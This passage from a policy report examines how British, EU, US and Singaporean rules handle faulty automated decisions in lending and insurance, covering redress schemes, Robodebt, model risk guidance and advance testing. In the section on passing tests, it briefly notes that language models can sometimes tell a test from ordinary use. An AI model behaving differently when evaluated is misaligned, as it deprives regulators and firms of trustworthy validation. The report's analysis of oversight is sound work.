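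The regime does much less about shared mistakes, although Mills notes that it could cover AI model developers that meet the criteria. International work does not obviously fill the gap either. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across the G20, consulted in 2026 on 12 practices for responsible AI adoption. Business Quarter reports that they cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm can do all of these well without knowing what other firms use.

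The designation criteria are the harder limit, because they require a threat to the whole system. A supplier whose model led five lenders to refuse the same 100,000 creditworthy people would probably not qualify. The refusals would seriously harm those people, but the supplier's service would not have been interrupted and no bank would be in danger.

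## What compensation can and cannot repair

A regulator that finds harm late can still make the firm compensate the people affected, and the FCA's approach relies on this to make up for bad decisions that nobody stopped in time. To do so, the firm has to find the people it harmed, establish what should have happened to them and value the difference in money, and either it or someone else must have enough money to pay them.

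### What a lender would need to put things right

The smaller hypothetical lender's model misread weekly pay for three months and wrongly refused about 1,800 of its 180,000 applicants. To find and contact them, the lender needs each applicant's income record exactly as the supplier sent it, the model version that decided the case, the decision, and the applicant's contact details. It can then correct the pay format, rerun all 180,000 applications and list the people whose decision changes.

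If the lender stored only the income figure that the model calculated, it cannot tell a misread weekly wage from a genuinely low one. It could only narrow the search to the 7,200 weekly-paid people it refused in those months, three-quarters of them correctly. It may not have their addresses, because data protection law requires firms to delete personal data they no longer need, and a lender has less reason to keep a refused applicant's details than a customer's.

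The rerun also shows what should have happened, as long as the lender can still run the old model. If the supplier has withdrawn it, recorded reasons for the decisions help. If the record shows that the model refused someone for missed payments, the pay format probably made no difference, but if it refused them for low income, a person can check the income by hand. It is harder to tell what should have happened when an AI system can give different answers to the same input. If a language model reads the payslips and approves an applicant in 70 of 100 reruns, the Consumer Duty does not settle whether the lender should treat the refusal as wrong or pay 70% of the loss.

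The loss is easy to calculate for people who borrowed elsewhere. Someone who wanted to borrow £10,000 over four years at 10% and had to accept 14% from another lender pays about £840 more in total. But an applicant who gave up and went without a car has no paperwork to prove the loss. If they also turned down a job that needed a car, the loss could be many times larger, and the lender's records would not show it.

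At the average of £300 each assumed earlier, compensation comes to £540,000. A small lender might be unable to pay, which was one of Shavell's reasons for favouring safety regulation. Wonga, a British payday lender known for automated decisions within minutes, collapsed in August 2018 after a surge of complaints about past loans. Its administrators paid former borrowers about 4p per pound of compensation owed. If a supplier caused the fault, the lender must still compensate its customers, then try to recover the money under a contract that may cap what the supplier owes.

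### Motor finance commission

Britain's largest current redress exercise, which concerns car loans, has had trouble at each of these points. Most people who buy a car on credit arrange the loan through the dealer, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Under a discretionary commission arrangement, the dealer could choose the customer's interest rate from a range and earned more by choosing a higher one. Customers often knew nothing about the arrangement.

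The FCA's *PS20/8*, the policy statement behind the ban on this practice, reports that in March 2019 the regulator found the practice to be widespread and many firms to be breaking the disclosure rules. The pandemic delayed the ban until 28 January 2021. The FCA estimated that the ban would save customers £165 million a year, which implies that they overpaid by about £300 million in the 22 months between the finding and the ban.

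The ban protected future borrowers, but past borrowers still had to complain individually. In January 2024 the FCA paused the handling of some of these complaints while it examined whether lenders had disclosed commissions adequately. That October the Court of Appeal ruled in favour of three borrowers, holding that the dealers had owed them a duty of loyalty and that an undisclosed commission was therefore a kind of bribe. The ruling exposed lenders to claims on a very large number of loans.

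On 1 August 2025, the UK Supreme Court removed most of that exposure in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited*. The judges held that a car dealer obviously pursues its own interests and owes the customer no such loyalty. One borrower, Marcus Johnson, still won under a law against unfair credit relationships. The commission on his loan was 55% of the total charge for credit, and the paperwork concealed the lender's right of first refusal on the dealer's customers. The lender had to pay him the commission with interest.

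The test of unfairness depends heavily on the facts of each case, so applying it to millions of loans one by one would take many years. The FCA instead wrote a single set of rules for a compensation scheme, which it confirmed on 30 March 2026. The scheme covers agreements made between 6 April 2007, when the Financial Ombudsman Service began to cover consumer credit, and 1 November 2024. A borrower may qualify if the lender failed to disclose a discretionary commission, a commission of at least 39% of the cost of credit and at least 10% of the loan, or a contract that tied the dealer to the lender. The estimates below come from the FCA (2026).

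| | Proposal, October 2025 | Final scheme, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible agreements | 14.2 million | 12.1 million |
| Expected take-up | 85% | 75% |
| Redress | £8.2 billion | £7.5 billion |
| Cost of running the scheme | £2.8 billion | £1.6 billion |
| Total cost to firms | £11 billion | £9.1 billion |
| Average payment per agreement | £695 | £829 |

With a scheme, firms would spend about 21p on administration for every pound of redress. The FCA estimates that handling the complaints without one would cost over £6 billion more.

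To estimate borrowers' losses, the FCA compared interest rates on loans with and without discretionary commission, and concluded that the commission's average effect equalled 17% of the borrower's rate. On a four-year £10,000 loan at 10%, a rate 17% lower would be 8.3%, saving the borrower about £357. Most borrowers receive the average of this estimated loss and the commission, plus interest, so if the commission was £700, the payment would be about £530 before interest. A cap reduces the payment in about one in three cases. About 90,000 people whose cases closely resemble Johnson's would get the whole commission back.

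This method gives the same adjustment to a borrower whose dealer added a little to the rate and one whose dealer added a lot. Better records would have allowed a more exact adjustment. According to the FCA's *Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme Technical Annex 1* (2026), the loan data that lenders supplied for 2017 to 2022 include the dealer's base rate for only about 44% of loans, and the type of commission is unknown for about 11%. Records from before 2014 are so sparse that the FCA used judgement rather than measurement to set the adjustment at 21%, about midway between 17% and the 26% that would on average equal repaying the commission.

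If a lender no longer knows how much commission it paid, it can ask a third party such as a credit reference agency, or estimate the amount from similar customers. If neither works, it must use a median figure set by the FCA, according to the FCA's *Further information for firms on the Motor Finance Compensation Scheme* (2026). A lender that cannot produce evidence of disclosure must assume disclosure was inadequate, as *The motor finance redress scheme takes shape* explains.

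Under the FCA's *CONRED 6 Motor finance commission consumer redress scheme (2007-2014)* (2026), if a lender has failed, the duty to pay can pass to a company that took over the loan during its fixed term. This does not help borrowers whose loans no company took over. Lenders still in business must hold enough money in a UK company to cover their liabilities, and the FCA has said it may restrict the business of any that do not.

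The FCA had expected lenders to compensate millions of people in 2026 and most of the rest by the end of 2027. The lending arms of Volkswagen, Mercedes-Benz and Crédit Agricole then challenged the scheme in the Upper Tribunal, as did Consumer Voice, which represents borrowers. Since July 2026 lenders have not had to calculate or pay compensation under the scheme. Law360 reported that in October the tribunal postponed the hearing so that expert witnesses could give evidence and the FCA would have to explain its calculations.

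While preparing its response to the challenges, the FCA found that it had misclassified some of the loans behind the 17% figure, according to Business Quarter's *FCA identifies motor finance calculation errors* (2026). The correction should change the figure by less than one percentage point and the average payment by less than £10. But the FCA had to apologise for the uncertainty and ask Barclays to pause its settlement offers to customers (Wraight, *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*, 2026). Before that, lenders had been free to make early offers that matched the scheme, but customers who accepted one gave up any further claim.

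The hearing will now run from 16 February to 3 March 2027. If the tribunal upholds the scheme and nobody appeals, the FCA expects payments to begin in 2027, about twenty years after the earliest loans. If the scheme has to be redesigned, people could wait until 2028 or later.

Payment protection insurance is better evidence that mass redress works, because firms eventually paid out more than £38 billion. Motor finance shows that a regulator can set compensation for 12.1 million agreements without a lawsuit for each, but the amount is an average, and the dispute over it has added at least a year. The delay also costs borrowers money. Interest on the compensation is simple, not compound, with a minimum rate of 3% a year. At that minimum, £500 grows to £575 in five years. A borrower who carried the missing £500 as credit card debt at 20% would owe about £1,240 by then.

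### Losses that money repairs badly

An overpayment is a loss of money, so money can repair it, even if slowly. But being refused credit or insurance may lead to a much larger loss.

Suppose an insurer's model wrongly refuses home insurance to 1,000 people who cannot get it elsewhere, and one of them then has a fire that does £180,000 of damage. The average loss is £180 per refusal. An average payment, like the adjustment in the motor finance scheme, would give £180 to each of the 999 people who had no fire and leave the other person £179,820 short. The insurer could pay that person's claim as though it had issued the policy, but it would first need to learn about the fire from someone who was never its customer.

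A business that closes because it could not get a loan is harder to compensate. If a café owner cannot borrow £15,000 to replace a broken kitchen and shuts two months later, the loss is the profit the café would have made over the following years. Nobody can observe that profit, and the lender can reasonably argue that many cafés fail anyway.

Compensation cannot return a foreclosed home once another family is living in it. In August 2018 the US bank Wells Fargo disclosed that an error in its mortgage software had led it to wrongly deny, or fail to offer, loan modifications (easier repayment terms) to about 625 struggling borrowers. About 400 of them had since lost their homes to foreclosure. The bank set aside $8 million, or about $12,800 for each of the 625. Later that year it raised its counts to about 870 borrowers and 545 lost homes. Some of these borrowers might have lost their homes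 even with easier terms.

Distress has no market price, so those who compensate people for it use rough scales. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms in Britain, typically awards up to £300 for a mistake that caused more than everyday annoyance, and over £1,500 only when the effects were severe. A lender can quite easily pay 1,800 people the same amount, but it cannot tell from its own files which of them lost sleep for a week and which became ill.

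### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that distress can continue long after a refund. Between 2015 and 2019, the scheme recovered supposed overpayments of social security benefits. It used simple automation, not AI. A computer divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight.

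Averaging fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in a café in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for 13 fortnights with no income. Averaging makes it look as though the student earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it from the agency in 13 of them. The government then asked people to disprove the debt, often with years-old payslips, and treated the averaged figure as correct if they did not.

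Staff had checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand, but by late 2016 the automated system was issuing about 20,000 notices a week. Complaints and press reports followed almost at once, and in 2017 a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal against those rulings or change its method. It relied on averaging alone until November 2019, when it conceded a court case brought by one of the people it had pursued. The problem had been detected within months of the full launch, but stopping it took more than three years.

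A class action revealed that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Under a settlement that a federal judge approved in June 2021, the government refunded what it had collected, cancelled the rest and paid another A$112 million. The extra payment averaged less than A$300 per person, mainly for the time people had gone without their money.

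A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging would need a change in the law. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, decided against recommending a general compensation scheme because the effects on people varied so much that each case would need individual attention. She suggested that raising benefit payments would be a better use of the money.

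The claimants reopened their case because of evidence the commission uncovered, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. Split equally among the 433,000 people, that would be about A$1,100 each. This would more than compensate people who received only a few worrying letters, but it would fall far short for the families of the dead.

The Australian government was well placed to compensate the people harmed by Robodebt. It knew whom it had pursued and how much each person had paid, and it could not go bankrupt. It refunded the money fairly quickly once it gave in, but it took until 2025 to agree a sum that reflected the rest of the harm.

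### When the adviser is a chatbot

People who follow a general-purpose chatbot's advice may have nobody to compensate them, even if their loss is easy to measure. By contrast, if a retired teacher moves a pension on a regulated adviser's bad advice and loses £30,000, the teacher can complain to the adviser and then, for free, to the ombudsman, which can order the adviser to pay. If the adviser has gone out of business, the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, funded by the industry, can pay up to £85,000 for bad investment advice.

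If the same advice came from a general-purpose chatbot, whose maker is not authorised to give financial advice, the teacher would normally have neither route. The teacher could sue, but would have to persuade a court that the chatbot's maker owed them a duty of care, probably despite terms of use that disclaim financial advice. The teacher may well have a full transcript of the advice, and the company may be worth hundreds of billions, but it has no established legal duty to pay.

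Mills found that around 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. The consumer survey mentioned earlier suggests that most people do not know they would have no formal recourse. One in five UK adults is open to letting AI make decisions for them, and demand is strongest for debt advice, pensions and investments, where a mistake can cost far more than a poor savings rate.

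Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, according to Mills. For most chatbot users, the realistic alternative may be a search engine, a relative or a guess, and none of these gives them access to an ombudsman. A chatbot that gave better answers than those could leave people better off on average, even without a right to redress. Making its owner liable for every answer about money might lead the owner to block such questions.

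The gap does the most harm when a chatbot replaces a regulated adviser, or sounds so much like one that people take risks they would otherwise avoid. Mills proposes a trusted public-interest AI service to help people understand their finances, and changes to the boundary of FCA regulation. The service would give people another source of help, but only a change to the boundary could give the teacher a claim against the chatbot's maker.

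### What good records make possible

Much of the imprecision in the motor finance scheme comes from dealers' poor records. A dealer who raised a customer's rate may not have recorded the lower rate the customer could have had. If a pricing model had set the rate, the lender could have stored the model's inputs and version, rerun it without the commission and calculated each borrower's exact loss.

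Wells Fargo's error affected decisions from 2010 onwards, but because it was the same error throughout, the bank could recalculate those decisions and identify the borrowers it had wrongly denied. If staff had judged each case in their own way, the bank would have had no single error to correct and no reliable way to tell which refusals were mistaken.

Robodebt is the better evidence on speed. Because the Australian government had a record of each debt and of what people had repaid, it began sending refunds in July 2020, about eight months after it stopped averaging, and people did not have to apply. A quarter of eligible borrowers are expected never to take part in the motor finance scheme. But the Australian government did not have the payslips to work out what each person owed, so it refunded everything it had collected on averaged debts, even though some people probably had been overpaid.

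A firm can keep good records and still not review them. Wells Fargo corrected its original error in October 2015 but disclosed the harm almost three years later. Firms may also keep the wrong data. The motor finance lenders stored the rate each customer paid, but often not the rate the dealer had started from.

The motor finance rules offer one useful answer to this. They require a lender without evidence to assume that the missing evidence would have counted against it. If the FCA applied the same presumption to automated refusals, a lender that had not kept its original income records would have to compensate all 7,200 weekly-paid people it refused, at a cost of £2.16 million. With the records, it would pay £540,000 to the 1,800 it had wronged. Storing 180,000 loan applications for a few years would cost a tiny fraction of the £1.62 million difference.

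## Whether requirements set in advance do better

Making a lender pay for missing records helps only after somebody has found a fault, but a requirement set in advance applies from the first day. The EU has written such requirements for credit scoring and some insurance. American bank supervisors have had similar requirements for models since 2011, and Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has had them since 2024. Singapore issued its own in October 2026. The same questions apply to these requirements as to the FCA's approach, starting with which failures they would have caught.

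### What the EU asks of lenders and insurers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, attaches duties to a list of high-risk uses. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that two of them concern retail finance. One is evaluating a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score, and the other is assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. The credit category excludes fraud detection, and the list leaves out home and motor insurance. The high-risk duties would therefore not apply to an insurer whose model wrongly refused home cover to 1,000 people.

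Suppose the smaller hypothetical lender operated in Ireland and had built its own model. Before launch, it would have to identify the foreseeable risks to applicants, reduce them, and test the model against thresholds set in advance. Its training data would have to be representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The model would have to log events automatically while it ran, and the lender would have to keep the logs for at least six months. The staff overseeing the model would need to understand its limits and be able to overrule or stop it, but the Act does not require them to review each refusal.

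A refused applicant could also ask for an explanation of the model's role and the main reasons for the decision. This might help more with the weekly-pay fault than any test before launch. An applicant who learned that the lender had put their income at £500 a month, when they earned £500 a week, could expose the fault on its first day. British data protection law gives people a related right to contest fully automated decisions, but few refused applicants are likely to use either right.

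No outsider has to approve the model. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, notes that insurers assess their own systems without an outside audit, and the same procedure applies to lenders. A firm that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that moved the date, explains that the technical standards for compliance and the national oversight bodies were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Even after December 2027, the duties will mostly not apply to systems already in use until their design changes significantly. A lender could launch a model that November and run it unaltered for years without having to meet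 them.

### Model risk management, step by step

The Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 covers banks that use their own models to calculate capital. If one of these banks made the hypothetical lender's loans, it would first have to identify the model. SS1/23 defines a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns inputs into outputs. The bank would then list all its models and rank them by complexity and importance. Importance depends partly on how many customers a model affects and partly on its potential effect on the bank's finances. Twenty lost loans a day would barely affect a big bank's profits, so a model that treated applicants badly might still rank low.

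The bank's board then approves a framework for managing models, and a named senior manager takes responsibility for it. The developers document the model's purpose, data, assumptions and tests. People who did not build the model validate it by questioning its logic and testing it on cases that were not used to build it. After launch, the bank monitors the model and revalidates it periodically. If the model performs badly, the bank can adjust its results, restrict its use or withdraw it.

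The American guidance of 2011, known as SR 11-7, follows much the same sequence. Its central idea is "effective challenge", meaning that reviewers need enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to force a change. It also told banks to review each model at least once a year, and to verify that data from inside and outside the bank remained accurate and complete. The data check might have caught the weekly-pay fault before the model refused anybody, if a bank had compared the supplier's first new file with the previous week's and noticed the change in format.

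The guidance did not stop Wells Fargo from wrongly denying mortgage help to hundreds of borrowers. The software error behind the denials lasted until October 2015, four and a half years after the guidance appeared. If the bank counted the software as a model, it should have had four annual reviews to find the error. Otherwise, its list of models omitted a program that affected whether borrowers kept their homes.

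### The American revision

On 17 April 2026 the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps validation, monitoring and effective challenge, and it says a bank should try to understand a supplier's model even if the supplier withholds the code. It drops the annual review and lets each bank decide how often to check a model.

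The guidance is also much weaker as a requirement. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they may still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas the 2011 version covered adverse consequences in general. Under the narrower wording, wrongly refusing an applicant counts mainly as lost business for the bank.

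The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, so it applies to a conventional credit-scoring model but not to a language model that reads payslips for it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell stresses that banks must still manage the excluded systems under their general duties, and that the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI. The agencies' position is close to the FCA's, for a similar reason.

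### Singapore's guidelines

Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, issued its final guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The main expectations, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), are that firms should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, and control the risks of third-party AI, all in proportion to how they use AI.

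The requirements for oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those for controls throughout a system's life take effect a year later. Departing from the guidelines is not an offence, but the regulator can take it into account when supervising a firm.

*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that firms that replied to the consultation strongly supported a principles-based approach. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, the law firm Linklaters judged the draft less prescriptive than the EU AI Act but still likely to require major compliance work. MAS will consult again in 2027 on whether AI agents need more guidance. According to Fintech News Singapore, it has also worked with firms on a framework for agents that covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when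 a person steps in, and what the firm records about important decisions.

### Which failures each would have caught

| Failure | EU AI Act | British and American model guidance | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender misreads weekly pay | Tests before launch miss it; explanations and logs shorten the search | A check on incoming data could catch it | Monitoring could catch it, from October 2028 |
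| AI agent pays 50,000 customers' bills twice | Payments are not on the high-risk list | Britain covers it if the bank counts the agent as a model; the US guidance excludes agents | Covered |
| Knight Capital's faulty order router | Not covered | Probably not a model | Not AI |
| Robodebt's income averaging | Probably not AI | Applies only to banks | Applies only to financial firms |
| Five lenders refuse the same people | Each lender could comply | Each bank could comply | Each firm could comply |

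The AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt, the most harmful automated scheme among these examples. The Act's high-risk list includes AI systems that public authorities use to reduce or reclaim benefits, which is what the Australian government was doing. But the Act is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, such as Robodebt's division of yearly income by 26. The FCA's technology-neutral approach has an advantage here, because the Consumer Duty would apply to a bank whether it used AI or fixed rules.

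None of the three would have detected the shared refusals. The EU will require suppliers to register high-risk systems in a database, but private lenders won't have to register which ones they use. Under the American guidance, a bank should consider faults that affect several of its own models at once, but that would not reveal that four competitors had bought the same model.

### What it costs and how long it lasts

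In 2021 the European Commission estimated the Act's costs for a high-risk system priced at about €170,000. The supplier would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to comply and another €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Firms using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These sums are small compared with the £540,000 of harm from one undetected weekly-pay fault.

The cost rises sharply for a company that has no quality management system, the set of procedures the Act requires around a high-risk product. A study for the Commission estimated that a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to run. With the set-up cost spread over five years, the total is €110,000 to €137,000 a year, or very roughly £95,000 to £120,000. A small lender would therefore spend about as much on the system as the weekly-pay fault cost applicants, which averaged £108,000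 a year, though the system should prevent other faults too. A large bank could count much of its existing governance towards the requirement. All these figures were forecasts, and legislators have since conceded that compliance is costing more than they expected.

British firms also worry about cost. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) summarises 67 responses to its plans for testing AI. Respondents described significant costs in validating each model, citing the computing power that tests need and the difficulty of making them repeatable. Only 15 of the 67 were regulated firms. Many of the others were consultancies and technology companies, some of which could profit from selling the tests.

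The AI Act also illustrates how slowly rules arrive. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. The credit-scoring duties will begin more than six and a half years after the proposal.

But the passages most vulnerable to new technology are the ones that define what a rule covers. The EU's list includes credit scoring but not an agent that pays bills, and the American guidance now leaves out generative AI. Rules about precautions can last much longer. The American examination guidance on credit scoring models, for example, lasted from 1997 until the April 2026 revision, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). That is a long time for guidance about a technology, though it does not prove that examiners still found it useful.

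### Passing the test

In January 2012, JPMorgan's chief investment office in London replaced the model that estimated how much its credit trades could lose. The office was breaching its risk limits under the old model and pressed for a quick decision. Reviewers in the bank's validation process approved a new model that cut the estimated risk by about half. The new model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The trades lost about $6.2 billion that year. The reviewers had carried out the required validation but had not forced a change to the model.

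American regulators measured cars' exhaust in a laboratory, using a driving pattern that manufacturers knew in advance. From the 2009 models onwards, Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the test, partly because the steering wheel hardly moved, and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. They passed for years, until West Virginia University researchers tested several on ordinary roads with portable equipment and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, and about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The EU has since added road tests.

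A lender could mislead itself unintentionally. Suppose a rule allowed a model to misjudge at most 2% of applicants, and the model misjudged 1% of those paid monthly but 10% of those paid weekly. If one applicant in ten were paid weekly and the rest monthly, the overall error rate would be 1.9% and the model would pass. A supplier that knew which past applications were in the test could also adjust its model to do well on them. Language models can sometimes distinguish a test from ordinary use.

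Respondents to the FCA similarly said that a model could behave very differently in use than it had in validation. They also asked whether 90% accuracy was good enough, or whether a model needed 95%. At 2,000 applications a day, the lower figure means 100 more wrong decisions daily. A regulator that set one figure for every lender would need to know how serious each kind of mistake is. If it let firms choose the figure, it would be returning to something like the Consumer Duty.

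Changing the test cases and keeping them secret would make cheating harder. Volkswagen's example suggests that regulators also need to measure what happens in normal use, which the FCA already asks firms to do.

### AI Live Testing

The FCA has tried to combine advance testing with monitoring in AI Live Testing, a voluntary programme in which firms try out AI systems in real conditions with the regulator's help. It is meant for systems that are ready to use. Respondents said that many AI trials succeed technically and then stall because firms are unsure what the rules require or lack the skills to go further. The FCA and its technical partner, Advai, a London company that specialises in checking AI systems, help each firm examine its risk controls and plan how to monitor the system once it is live.

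The first group started in October 2025. Financial Planning Today lists seven participants: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. According to Investment International's *FCA selects firms for second cohort to live test AI applications*, the second group was due to begin testing in April 2026 and has eight: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Scottish Widows again. Jones (2026) reports in *FCA chooses next cohort of firms for live AI testing* that the second group's projects include supporting investment decisions, explaining credit scores to consumers and detecting money laundering.

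The FCA does not plan to publish an evaluation of the programme until the first quarter of 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests found faults that the firms would have missed. The evaluation will be limited because the programme has only fifteen places, while the FCA oversees roughly 40,000 firms, and because firms that volunteer to let the regulator watch are probably more careful than the rest.

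The programme could still establish how much testing is enough for a particular use, which neither the EU nor the American agencies have settled. Some respondents wanted the FCA to keep the programme separate from its supervision of firms. That would encourage candour, but if the FCA never turned what it learned into expectations for all firms, the lender that most needed to test its model could choose not to apply.

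### Measures and the weaknesses they address

The table covers AI decisions about retail customers. "Nobody" means that no regulator in Britain, the EU, the United States or Singapore clearly requires the measure for those decisions.

| Measure | Weakness it addresses | Status | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged roll-out | A new fault reaches every customer at once | Nobody requires it | The FCA requires it in algorithmic trading; AI Live Testing gives volunteers a way to try it |
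| Automatic stop | Harm continues while staff look for the cause | Nobody requires it | Compulsory in trading; the FCA wants clear limits on agents; the EU will require only that a person can stop a high-risk system |
| Logging of each decision | The firm cannot trace a fault or find the people it harmed | Exists elsewhere | The EU will require logs for credit scoring and for life and health insurance pricing from December 2027 |
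| Incident reports | Other firms repeat a fault that one firm has already found | The FCA already expects it | The FCA wants reports of significant AI failures and near misses; the EU Act has its own duty to report serious incidents |
| Shared outcome data | Each firm sees too few mistakes to notice a common fault | Nobody requires it | Mills proposes that the FCA track outcomes across firms in near real time |
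| AI stress tests | Many firms react to the same shock in the same way | Nobody requires it | The Treasury Committee asked for them; the Bank of England offered AI scenarios within its existing tests |
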